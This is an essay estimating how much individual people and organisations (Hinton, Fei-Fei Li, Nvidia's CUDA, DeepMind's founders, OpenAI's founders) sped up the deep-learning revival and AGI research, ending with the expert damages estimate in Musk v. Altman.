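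AlexNet had 60 million adjustable weights. A network that large can overfit a small set of pictures, meaning that it memorises them without learning anything that applies to new ones. The ImageNet contest supplied 1.2 million pictures, or one for every 50 weights. PASCAL VOC, the leading contest of this type before ImageNet, had 19,737 pictures in 2010, or about one for every 3,000 weights. Even with ImageNet's pictures, the Toronto group had to add shifted and mirrored copies to reduce overfitting. They also used dropout, which switches off half the units in some layers at random during training so that no unit can rely on particular others.

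Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. Understanding AI estimates that training was hundreds of times faster on graphics cards than on an ordinary processor. If it was 200 times faster, the same training would have taken about three years on an ordinary processor.

None of this equipment was new in October 2012. Nvidia began selling the GTX 580 in November 2010, and the contest had begun that year. A smaller version of the network that fitted on a single card did only 1.2 percentage points worse. A team with Krizhevsky's code could probably have won the 2011 contest. So from about 2011 the revival depended on somebody putting the parts together, and without the people who did, it would have been delayed for as long as others took to do the same.

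### Fei-Fei Li and ImageNet

ImageNet had no obvious substitute. Russakovsky and colleagues list the other image collections of the time. Tiny Images had 80 million pictures, but they were only 32 pixels across and nobody had checked the labels by hand. Lotus Hill had detailed labels for 636,748 images and video frames, but it wasn't free. In LabelMe, labellers could call an object whatever they liked. COCO, which came out in 2014, five years after Li published ImageNet, had 328,000 pictures, about a quarter as many as the ImageNet contest's set. In an epilogue to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton called Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

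The five-year gap is weak evidence of how long the world would have waited, because nobody had a reason to build a second ImageNet while the first was available. Google and Facebook had far more photographs than Li did and could have paid people to label them. But suppose that the expected wait was five years. ImageNet was ready three years before AlexNet used it, so by the formula $m\,e^{-s/m}$ the expected delay is

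$$5\,e^{-3/5} \approx 2.7 \text{ years}$$

This delay applies only to image recognition. Speech recognition researchers had their own recordings, and deep networks were already beating the older methods at recognizing speech in 2011.

Li also turned the dataset into a contest, and this may have mattered as much as the pictures. Malik remembers telling Hinton that he would need results on the real-world datasets vision researchers used in order to convince them. Neural networks had done well on small datasets, but vision researchers regarded those as toys. Sceptics could not easily dismiss a contest with a hidden test set, run by someone with no stake in neural networks.

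### Jensen Huang and CUDA

CUDA had closer competition. ATI, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, announced a cruder tool for general calculation in 2006, the same year as CUDA. Apple and other companies published OpenCL, an open standard for the same purpose, at the end of 2008. Ian Buck, who led the work on CUDA, had already built a similar programming language as a student at Stanford. People who played video games would have paid for the chips in any case.

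Huang's contribution was to keep funding CUDA, though not for the sake of neural networks. Understanding AI reports that CUDA downloads fell for three years after 2009, and that board members worried that Nvidia's low share price would attract corporate raiders. In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech. Hinton told a conference audience of about a thousand that they should buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one, which it refused to give him.

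If the wait for a substitute for CUDA was two years, the six years between CUDA's announcement and AlexNet would have absorbed nearly all of it, leaving an expected delay of about five weeks. But OpenCL's backers were competing with CUDA and might have moved more slowly without it. If the wait was five years, the expected delay is about a year and a half.

### Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio

AlexNet was a convolutional network, a kind LeCun developed in the late 1980s. It applies the same small set of weights to every part of a picture, so once it learns to find an edge in one corner, it can find one anywhere. Malik traces the layered design to Kunihiko Fukushima, who had not trained it with backpropagation. LeCun added backpropagation. Without him, someone else would have had more than twenty years to do the same before the chips and pictures arrived. Even if the expected wait was ten years,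 LeCun's design brought the 2012 result forward by only about one year.

Bengio's research is harder to find in AlexNet. From 2006 he and Hinton worked a good deal on unsupervised pre-training, in which a network is first trained to find patterns in unlabelled data. This work revived interest in deep networks, but Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton left pre-training out of AlexNet to simplify their experiments, although they expected it to help. Bengio was probably more important as a recruiter. In Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning* he remembers having to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks, because they feared, sometimes rightly, that reviewers would reject their papers. Bengio's absence alone would probably have delayed the revival by less than a year.

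### Who else was close in 2012

Several other groups had some of the same parts:

- In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford trained deep networks on graphics chips up to 70 times faster than on an ordinary dual-core processor. Their largest network had 100 million weights, more than AlexNet.
- In 2011 Dan Cireşan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues in Lugano, Switzerland, won a contest in reading traffic signs. Their networks misread about 0.5 per cent of the signs, while people misread about 1.2 per cent. LeCun's group in New York had the next-best program. In 2012 Cireşan's group improved on the best results for several other sets of images.
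- In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft used a deep network to transcribe telephone conversations. The share of words it got wrong fell from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent.
- By 2012 Google had a deep network for spoken searches that got 12.3 per cent of words wrong, compared with 16 per cent for its older system.
- In June 2012 a Google team that included Ng and Jeff Dean reported on a network with a billion connections. They had trained it on 16,000 processors with unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, and it had come to respond to cats. After further training on ImageNet it chose the right label out of 22,000 for 15.8 per cent of pictures, compared with 9.3 per cent for the best earlier program.

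Many of these groups had learned from Hinton, so the field was less crowded than it looks. Raina, Madhavan and Ng were speeding up the training of deep belief networks, which Hinton and two co-authors had introduced in 2006. Hinton and his students had worked with Microsoft's speech researchers, and one of his students helped build Google's speech network as an intern. A member of the team that built the video network had recently worked for him in Toronto.

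The Lugano group was the Toronto group's closest independent competitor. In 2011 it was training deep convolutional networks on graphics chips with ordinary backpropagation, which is most of AlexNet's method. The Toronto group cited this work and noted that their way of splitting a network over two chips resembled that of Cireşan, a member of the Lugano group. But the Lugano group had not tried its networks on a large set of ordinary photographs. The traffic-sign contest it entered used about 50,000 small pictures of 43 kinds of sign.

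Researchers at LeCun's university, New York University, were close as well. In the 2013 contest, LeCun's team had an error rate of 14.2 per cent, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had 13.5 per cent, and Zeiler's company Clarifai won with 11.7 per cent. All three beat AlexNet, but by then they had read the Toronto paper and could use its code. Without them, they would have needed longer than a year to reach these results.

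Suppose that in 2012 Lugano, New York and Google each had a 20 to 30 per cent chance a year of producing a result like AlexNet's without Toronto. The expected wait would be between 1.1 and 1.7 years. An obstacle shared by all three groups would make it longer, and there is some evidence of one. Around 2012 the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system, and Google was focusing mostly on unlabelled data. A fair estimate is therefore that losing AlexNet's three makers in 2012, but keeping all of Hinton's earlier work, would have delayed such a result by one to three years.

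Training under Hinton was not enough to make the combination obvious. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who finished his doctorate with Hinton in 2009, was on an MIT team that entered the first ImageNet contest in 2010. The team came fifth of eleven, with an error rate of 54.4 per cent.

### The disputes over credit

The arguments about who invented deep learning are evidence of multiple discovery. Paul Werbos described backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method of calculation in the same decade. LeCun published a version in 1985, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published theirs soon afterwards. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton acknowledge that several research groups discovered backpropagation.

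In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber complained that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton "heavily cite each other" and had left out Alexey Ivakhnenko, who published working methods for training deep networks in 1965 and described an eight-layer network in 1971. The dispute resumed in 2024, when Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Wadhwa (2024) reports in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point* that Schmidhuber and other critics objected that the prize overlooked Werbos and Shun-Ichi Amari, who had published a model of learning in 1972.

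If these claims of priority are right, Hinton was highly replaceable as an inventor, because other people would have had backpropagation decades before the chips were ready even if he had never worked on it. But the claims also show that publishing the method was not enough to make people use it. Werbos's thesis came twelve years before the 1986 paper, but the later paper set off a wave of research. Malik thinks the paper had more influence partly because it arrived when cognitive scientists were becoming interested in how a network might represent knowledge.

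Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher who studied in Lugano, fell out with his adviser there because the adviser held that only the first publication of an idea counts, while Dettmers thought that communicating an idea and making it work matter as much as having it. He imagines a genius who writes down every possible idea, locks the notes in a cupboard and dies. Other people rediscover everything and find the notes at the end of time. The genius had every idea first but affected almost nothing. Werbos and Ivakhnenko were far less obscure, but the example shows why winning a priority dispute doesn't settle a person's counterfactual impact.

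### The few who kept going

The best argument that Hinton was hard to replace is that he kept working on neural networks through decades when hardly anyone else wanted to. Between 1976 and 1986 he worked at four research institutions because he had trouble finding one that would let him study them. After the second wave of interest faded in the 1990s, Malik could name only "a few true believers": Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and Schmidhuber. Hinton says that even in 2007 people thought it inappropriate for a conference to have two papers on deep learning.

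Two of the other three had connections to Hinton. LeCun had spent a year in his group, and Bengio worked with him in a programme of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which spends largely public money. Hinton led the programme from 2004, and LeCun also belonged to it. Bengio credits CIFAR with promoting the new wave of deep learning, though he benefited from the programme and so isn't a neutral witness. The CIFAR-10 set of small pictures, on which Krizhevsky tested his early networks, is named after the institute. Bengio and Hinton were already professors in 2004 and might well have carried on without the programme. Its main effect was probably to keep scattered researchers in touch and to reassure students that the subject had a future, which would have helped in a field where a professor had to talk his students into joining.

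Hinton also trained an unusual number of the people who later led the field. The University of Toronto's *Six degrees of separation* counts more than 30 doctoral students. They include Sutskever, who later helped found OpenAI, Salakhutdinov, who directed AI research at Apple, and Brendan Frey, who started a company that applies deep learning to genetics. LeCun later headed AI research at Facebook. If Hinton had given up in 1995, many of these people would probably have worked on something else, because few other professors were supervising research on neural networks, though some would have had distinguished careers in any subject.

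However, the field may have needed only one stubborn group to survive. After AlexNet won, other researchers changed their minds quickly. The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years together, and most of them entered deep convolutional networks. Any equally clear success might have persuaded them, including one from Lugano, where Schmidhuber had kept working on deep learning outside the Canadian network. LeCun told VentureBeat that he'd had very little doubt that people would eventually adopt techniques like his. Hinton said of the whole decade of progress that followed, "It's all on the back of the progress in computer hardware."

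### How many years the revival would have lost

If Hinton had never worked in the field, it would have lost the Toronto networks, his students' work on speech at Microsoft and Google, and the deep belief networks that drew Ng's group and others back to the subject. LeCun would still have been there, since he had found a form of backpropagation before he met Hinton, and so would the Lugano group. If each had a 10 to 20 per cent chance a year of a decisive success from 2012 onwards, the expected wait for the first would have been between two and a half and five years.

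Faster chips make a much longer delay unlikely. By 2016 Nvidia's leading gaming card could do more than five times as much arithmetic per second as the GTX 580, so a student could have trained a network like AlexNet in about a day. With so many people able to try, somebody would probably have succeeded even if most professors still disapproved. A reasonable estimate is therefore that the revival would have come two to five years later without Hinton, between 2014 and 2017. This estimate rests on guesses about the rivals' chances. If the Lugano group was about to try ImageNet, the delay would probably have been closer to one year.

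Hinton was the hardest contributor to replace, mainly because so many of the people who might have replaced him had learned from him. Li was the second hardest, because nobody else was building anything like ImageNet, but a large company that wanted such a dataset could probably have paid to have one built within about two years.

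## The founding of DeepMind in 2010

DeepMind's founders started the company in 2010 to build AGI. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest two years later, so they weren't following the deep-learning revival. How much they changed the development of AI depends on who else was trying to build AGI at the time and how soon other groups would have reached DeepMind's results.

The fullest account is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), by Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours. He also drew on less friendly sources, including Suleyman, who has since fallen out with Hassabis, and Sutskever, who became a rival at OpenAI.

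### Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman

Demis Hassabis was a chess prodigy who worked on video games as a teenager and later ran his own studio, Elixir. Millicosm's *Book Review*, an essay on Mallaby's history, describes Hassabis's plan for a political game with hundreds of characters, each with its own personality. Computers at the time couldn't run it, and the cut-down version disappointed players. After the studio closed, Hassabis earned a doctorate in neuroscience. In 2009, at University College London, he met Shane Legg, a researcher from New Zealand. According to TIME, they founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, an activist and childhood friend of Hassabis.

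Legg had already tried to define what they wanted to build. As NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* mentions, he worked out a mathematical definition of intelligence during his doctorate with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It scores an agent $\pi$, meaning anything that acts and receives rewards, as follows:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An agent that plays chess perfectly and fails at everything else gets a low score. Nobody can compute the sum, because there is no general way to find $K$, but it suggests the practical test of giving one program many different games and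 seeing how well it learns them.

Hassabis told Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford University, that DeepMind's 2010 business plan was "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else", and that the investors who heard it were "quite confused" (McDowell, 2026). In the same interview, he called games the "perfect proving ground" for algorithms (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). A game keeps score automatically, and a program can play it millions of times.

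The method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. DeepMind's Atari program, DQN, saw only the pixels on the screen and the score. For each screen $s$ and each joystick action $a$, a neural network estimated $Q(s,a)$, the total future score. After each move, training pushed that estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the points just won, $s'$ is the next screen, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant points count for less. If a move leads to a screen from which the program expects to score, the estimate for that move goes up, even if the move itself won nothing. Credit for a point therefore spreads back to the moves that set it up. The first version, in December 2013, played seven games. By 2015 the same design had learned 49, as Google DeepMind recounts in its own history.

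Other researchers had already developed most of the parts of DeepMind's Atari-playing program. In 1992, Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained a network to play backgammon by having it play against itself. By 2012, Martin Riedmiller's group in Germany had taught a program with a deep network to drive a toy racing car from camera images. Researchers at the University of Alberta had built the Atari test bed that DeepMind used. Once AlexNet had shown how well deep networks could recognize images, somebody would probably have tried one on Atari within a couple of years, even without DeepMind.

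The founders' concern about safety was more unusual. In a 2011 LessWrong interview, Legg ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. He later led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis hoped that the best researchers would work in a single careful team, like the Manhattan Project, and the founders bargained for independent oversight when they sold the company.

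DeepMind probably needed both Hassabis and Legg. Hassabis had run a business and could recruit people like David Silver, the programmer from Elixir who later led the work on Go. Legg knew the small circle of people who took AGI seriously, and through them the pair met Peter Thiel, their first major investor. If so, removing either man would have prevented the company's founding, as in the second row of the table of Ann and Ben. Suleyman was probably less necessary to the founding, though he pressed hardest for oversight.

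### Who else was trying to build AGI

| Venture | Aim | Money and staff | Later record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind (2010) | AGI, starting with games | Sold for an estimated $650 million in 2014; about 400 staff a few years later | Atari, AlphaGo, AlphaFold |
| Vicarious (2010) | AGI, starting with vision and robots | $70 million by January 2015; over $250 million in all | Alphabet company bought the business in 2022 |
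| Numenta (2005) | Intelligent machines based on a theory of the brain | Seven full-time staff in its 2025 spin-off | Still at the research stage |
| Google Brain (2011) | Better machine learning for Google's products | Part-time at first, with Google's computers | Transformer (2017) |
| Academic AGI groups | AGI, through theory and prototypes | Small grants and volunteers | No result comparable to AlphaGo |

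Vicarious, in San Francisco, came closest to having the same plan. Its co-founder Scott Phoenix says in Freethink's *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence* that human-level AI could solve problems such as cancer and fusion power "in hours or days". This is DeepMind's two-step plan, and Vicarious was founded in the same year. If DeepMind's contribution was the decision to start a company to build AGI, then it brought that decision forward by almost no time, because Vicarious made the same decision independently.

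Vicarious also had rich backers. Fortune (2015) named Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk among them, and Vicarious later listed Jeff Bezos as well. But the company kept to designs based on neuroscience while most of the field was moving to ordinary deep networks. It also turned to industrial robots as a first step, with AGI as the "finish line". In April 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, bought the business. Intrinsic announced that a smaller team, including co-founder Dileep George, would join DeepMind.

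Numenta is weaker evidence of competition than it appears, because George helped found that company too. Vision Systems Design's *Numenta formed by Jeff Hawkins to apply neuroscience research to computing problems* lists him as Numenta's third founder and quotes Hawkins as wanting to put his "brain theory into practice". Two companies that shared a founder and a belief in copying the cortex were likely to succeed or fail together. Business Wire reported that twenty years later, Numenta moved its main research project into a non-profit with seven full-time employees.

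The academic groups were also close to DeepMind's founders. Legg had worked for Ben Goertzel, who organised conferences on AGI and led the open-source project OpenCog. Hutter had designed AIXI, a theoretical agent that would score as high as possible on a measure like Legg's but would need infinite computing power. Neither Goertzel nor Hutter had the money to hire dozens of engineers. Schmidhuber's group in Lugano had the strongest technical record of the academics who wanted general AI, and he founded his own company in 2014. He might have been the best replacement for DeepMind, but DeepMind had already hired several researchers from Lugano.

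Plenty of people wanted to build AGI in 2010, but only DeepMind combined that aim with enough money and a willingness to adopt deep learning as soon as it worked. Hassabis and Legg had studied the brain too, but they didn't insist that their programs resemble one.

### Google Brain and the difference between a deep-learning group and an AGI lab

DeepMind's founders had no part in starting Google Brain, which adopted deep learning even earlier and had far more computing power. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Google Brain*, Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, met Andrew Ng in a company kitchen early in 2011. Ng told him about an internal experiment with neural networks, and Dean joined it in the 20% of his time that Google let staff spend on their own projects.

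The group described its purpose in terms of Google's existing business. *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* (Dean and Ng, 2012) announced the network that learned to respond to cats, and gave speech recognition, computer vision and spam filtering as example uses of machine learning. Dean and Ng wanted smarter computers to make "everyday tasks much easier".

A product group can use the same networks and chips as an AGI lab and still make different choices. It has reason to move on once a speech system makes few enough errors to please customers, and its engineers have no particular reason to ask who should control a superintelligence. An AGI lab cares more about whether the same program can also learn something else. It will spend years on Go, which has almost no commercial value, because the game tests planning. The lab also attracts people who want to build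 AGI, and shows rivals and governments that someone is trying.

But Google Brain, the product group, produced the more important invention, the transformer behind today's large language models. Its researchers and their colleagues first tested it on translation. So a lab didn't need a stated aim of AGI to invent the technology, though it may have needed one to spend heavily on it before anyone knew its uses. Google Brain could have replaced much of DeepMind's effect on how fast AI developed, but little of its effect on the character of the field.

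### Google's purchase

By 2013 DeepMind was running short of money. Salaries in the field were rising, Thiel would not pay for the next stage, and Hassabis was spending half his time looking for investors in California. Musk, who held a small stake, wanted to buy the company. In Mallaby's account, he also boasted about it to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which helped bring in Google as a rival bidder. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after a conversation with Zuckerberg, who seemed to him no more excited by AI than by virtual reality. He chose Google mainly because it could supply the computers. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* puts the price at an estimated $650 million.

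Digitopoly's review of the book calls it "difficult to imagine an alternative path", since London had so few investors willing to fund such a risky and expensive project. But at least three buyers were interested, so DeepMind would have had a rich owner in any case. If Musk had bought it, he might have had one less reason to help start OpenAI, but he might not have been able to pay for the computers. OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that a separate company could raise enough money, but by then investors had seen AlphaGo and language models.

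Mallaby reports the bids and conversations, although several of these accounts depend on Hassabis's memory of events in which he comes off well. Mallaby's judgement that AI is "being willed into the world by a remarkably small number of people", quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, is an inference. Thirty hours with one founder can show how determined he was, but not what would have happened without him. Mallaby also leans towards the view that a race to build AI was inevitable. The two views are compatible only if other people would have taken the places of those few.

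Millicosm also objects to the book's inference that Google's bureaucracy held back a brilliant scientist. Millicosm calls this a "Google dumb, Demis smart" story and points out in the review that Google had invented the transformer and designed its own AI chips.

### Go

According to Google DeepMind's history, experts considered AlphaGo "a decade ahead of its time". This had some basis, since in 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that a machine would need perhaps ten more years to beat a top professional without a head start. Programs of that time played like strong amateurs. They chose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that win most often.

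That guess was out of date within months. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, reported training a convolutional network to predict the moves of expert players. It chose the expert's move 44 per cent of the time on one collection of games. Without any search, it consistently beat GNU Go, a well-known older program, and it won a few games against a much stronger one. Clark and Storkey worked independently of DeepMind and reported this first step slightly earlier. Later the same month Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Sutskever and Silver reported a larger network, built at Google and DeepMind, that predicted 55 per cent of expert moves.

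Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu at Facebook took the next step in November 2015 with Darkforest, which combined tree search with a network that predicted several moves ahead. It reached 5 dan on a popular Go server, level with the best programs then known. Tian and Zhu had read both of the 2014 papers, so they weren't fully independent of DeepMind, but they could have started from the Edinburgh paper alone. They knew nothing of AlphaGo, which had secretly beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none the month before.

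Unlike Facebook's Darkforest, AlphaGo had a second network that estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games that the first network played against versions of itself. This let the program judge a position without playing it out to the end. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind's paper had 20 authors, compared with two for Facebook's. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 176 graphics chips.

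Within about a year of that paper, a program from the Chinese company Tencent was beating leading professionals, but this shows only how long the method took to copy. Without the paper, Facebook or one of the established Go programmers would have had to find the second network or something as good. They already had the first network, the search and an obvious goal, so one to three years is a more reasonable estimate of DeepMind's lead than ten.

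### Protein structure

The gap was larger for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding the shape by experiment can take years. In CASP, a contest held every two years, research groups predict shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. DeepMind's first AlphaFold ranked first in 2018. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, while the next-best method's was 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold 2 scored 244 on the organisers' combined measure, and the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, scored 91.

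Both groups relied on mutations that tend to occur together. If two distant parts of the chain touch when it folds, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. A program can therefore compare a protein with its relatives in other species, look for positions that change together, and infer which parts lie close to each other. Biologists had known this for decades, and by 2016 Jinbo Xu in Chicago was using deep networks to find such pairs. AlphaFold 2 went much further, using a design related to the transformer to process the relatives' sequences and the distances together, and it produced the positions of the atoms directly.

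Baker's group then built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and published it in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published its full method. The group had heard DeepMind outline its approach at the end of CASP14 and built on what they heard. RoseTTAFold therefore shows how quickly a very good laboratory could follow DeepMind, but it doesn't prove that the academics were about eight months behind, as people sometimes claim.

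The 2020 runner-up wasn't fully independent either, since everyone in the contest had had two years to learn from the first AlphaFold. Its error was still three times as large as DeepMind's, so without DeepMind the delay would probably have been longer than one contest. A decade seems too long, because Baker's group responded quickly, which shows that it needed only a few ideas. Two to five years seems a fair estimate. DeepMind's main advantage was probably a large full-time team with one goal, which a university finds hard to fund. Google's computers can't explain the lead, since training took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips for a few weeks.

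### An early lab on a different route

The strongest case that DeepMind sped up AGI rests on people and money. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of about £470 million for 2018 alone, more than twice what Vicarious ever raised, and Google covered it. Researchers could now work on AGI for a good salary, and AlphaGo's match, which Hassabis now calls "maybe the start of the modern AI era", showed the public what they were doing.

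DeepMind brought serious spending on AGI forward by about three to five years if, after AlexNet's success, there was a 20 to 30 per cent chance each year from 2013 that somebody else would fund a large AGI lab committed to deep learning. On that assumption, the lab would be expected to start between 2016 and 2018. OpenAI started sooner, in 2015, but its founders were partly reacting to Google's ownership of DeepMind, so its date doesn't show when such a lab would have started without DeepMind. The figure could be lower if Facebook's new research laboratory, which LeCun had led since late 2013, would have taken up the same aim.

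That isn't the same as bringing ChatGPT forward by three to five years, because DeepMind was working on something else. Millicosm notes that language models were never as central to DeepMind's strategy as to OpenAI's. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force. DeepMind may even have slowed the arrival of chatbots slightly, because some of the gifted people it employed to work on games, weather and proteins might otherwise have worked on language.

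However, chatbot developers did eventually adopt trial and error. They now train a transformer to predict text, and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Legg co-wrote the 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers that developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements supply the reward. The researchers tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. But reinforcement learning had been an academic subject since the 1980s, and OpenAI had its own specialists. If DeepMind had never existed, and OpenAI had started anyway, the direct delay to chatbots would probably have been less than a year.

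Hassabis never fully changed course. He gave up the day-to-day running of DeepMind in August 2026. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* that he had been most animated when talking about his drug-discovery company. By then, Google's models were about six months behind the leaders at writing code.

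## The founding of OpenAI in 2015

Google already had Google Brain when it bought DeepMind in 2014, so it then owned two of the strongest AI groups in the world. In December 2015, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever founded OpenAI, a nonprofit that aimed to build AGI for the public's benefit. Musk later fell out with the other three and sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026.

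The trial produced a lot of evidence about who had been indispensable, but much of it came from people with billions of dollars at stake. By then OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The emails and private notes the founders wrote from 2015 to 2018 are more reliable than their testimony, because nobody knew then how valuable the lab would become.

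### What each founder brought

Musk brought money and a famous name. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that he gave OpenAI about $38 million, including $12.7 million in rent for its offices. The other $25 million or so equals about five of the $5 million quarterly donations he made in 2016 and 2017. He and Altman were OpenAI's first co-chairs, and Musk's lawyers argued that his name gave the project instant credibility with researchers.

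Altman, who ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in and advises start-ups, did the early organising. In February 2015 he wrote in an essay that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May he emailed Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. A month later he sent a plan for a team of seven to ten people and a foundation that would own the technology. Y Combinator's charity, YC.org, collected Musk's first donations while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption.

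Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, did much of the recruiting. He asked Bengio who the best researchers were, drew up a list, and hired nine of them by December 2015.

Sutskever gave the lab scientific standing. He had helped build AlexNet, and in 2014 he was the lead author of influential research at Google on translating with neural networks. He turned down a large offer from Google to stay. He said in 2016 that he had left partly because OpenAI's people were strong and largely because of its mission.

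### Musk's testimony

The Indian Express reported that Musk testified he had come up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people, taught them everything he knew, and provided "all of the initial funding". His own expert gave a lower figure for the funding. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk is looking for a $134 billion payout from OpenAI*, Musk's court filing put his share of the seed funding at roughly 60 per cent.

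The idea is also hard to credit to one person. Musk may well have suggested something like it in conversation, but Altman put the proposal in writing, and Musk agreed to it.

Musk traced the founding to a quarrel with Larry Page. He said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Page then called him a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls this an "oft-told story", so Musk probably didn't invent it for the trial. But the quarrel explains only why Musk took part. Altman was already worried about AI, and anyone in the field could see how far ahead Google was.

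Musk said that Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin had repeatedly tried to keep Sutskever at Google, and that Page never spoke to Musk again after Sutskever left. If so, Page at least thought Musk was responsible for Sutskever's departure. That is compatible with Sutskever's explanation, since Musk was one of the people behind the mission that attracted him. Musk's account doesn't show whether Sutskever would have refused the same job from Altman and Brockman alone.

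William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, tried to show that Musk had contributed less than he claimed. He asked Musk whether he had given anywhere near the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI announced at its launch. Musk answered that "in strict monetary terms" he had given $38 million, though he had posted in 2023 that he gave $100 million. Bloomberg reported that Savitt also brought up Musk's role in recruiting the researcher Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI to Tesla, and an email in which Musk said he had no problem with his company Neuralink approaching OpenAI's staff. According to KEYT, Savitt said in his opening statement that Musk visited infrequently, offered advice and sometimes shouted at staff for being too slow.

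Musk also testified that he was the only one of them who could phone Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and get an answer. That was probably true in 2015, but Microsoft wanted to compete with Google and had its own reasons to be interested in OpenAI. Nadella sent the lab's launch announcement to other Microsoft executives the day after the founding, and in 2016 Microsoft gave the lab discounted computing in return for being named as a sponsor. Microsoft's large investments came only after Musk had left the board.

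Some of the best evidence that Musk mattered to OpenAI comes from Brockman's private journal, which suggests that Brockman regarded OpenAI as partly Musk's even though he wanted Musk gone. In September 2017, when the founders were arguing about control, Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". Two months later he wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him".

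### Wazzan's estimate

Musk's lawyers hired C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist and venture capitalist, to estimate how much of OpenAI's gains he could claim. Wazzan concluded that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 per cent of the value of OpenAI's nonprofit. He used four inputs:

| Input | Its weakness as evidence of Musk's impact |
| --- | --- |
| Musk's share of donations before he left the board in 2018 | Another donor might have given the money |
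| The stake that a 2017 proposal would have given him in a new company | It depended on his investing $100 million, which he never did |
| His stake in xAI | It concerns a different company, founded eight years later |
| His advice, recruiting and introductions | Wazzan gave them no separate value |

The nonprofit owned a little more than a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit business, which investors had valued at $500 billion. If its share was 26.2 per cent, a figure that appears in the court papers, half of the nonprofit's stake was worth

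$$0.50 \times 0.262 \times 500 = 65.5 \text{ billion dollars}$$

This matches the lower end of the range in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026), which gives $65.5 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI. Three-quarters of the same stake would be only about $98 billion, so the upper end must also rest on a higher value for the stake. With another $13.3 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft, the total is the $79 billion to $134 billion that newspapers reported. Musk's filing, which DW quotes, justified these sums by comparing him to an early start-up investor, who can gain many times the original investment. The $65.5 billion from OpenAI alone is more than 1,700 times what Musk gave.

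OpenAI's lawyers asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude the estimate. In their *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), they objected that Wazzan had never explained how he turned four inputs into one range. He had listed Musk's stakes in five companies but used only the largest, in xAI. When they asked how much of the 50 to 75 per cent came from Musk's donations, he said all of it. When they asked whether any of it came from anything else, he answered, "All of it is attributed to all of it. I haven't parsed it out."

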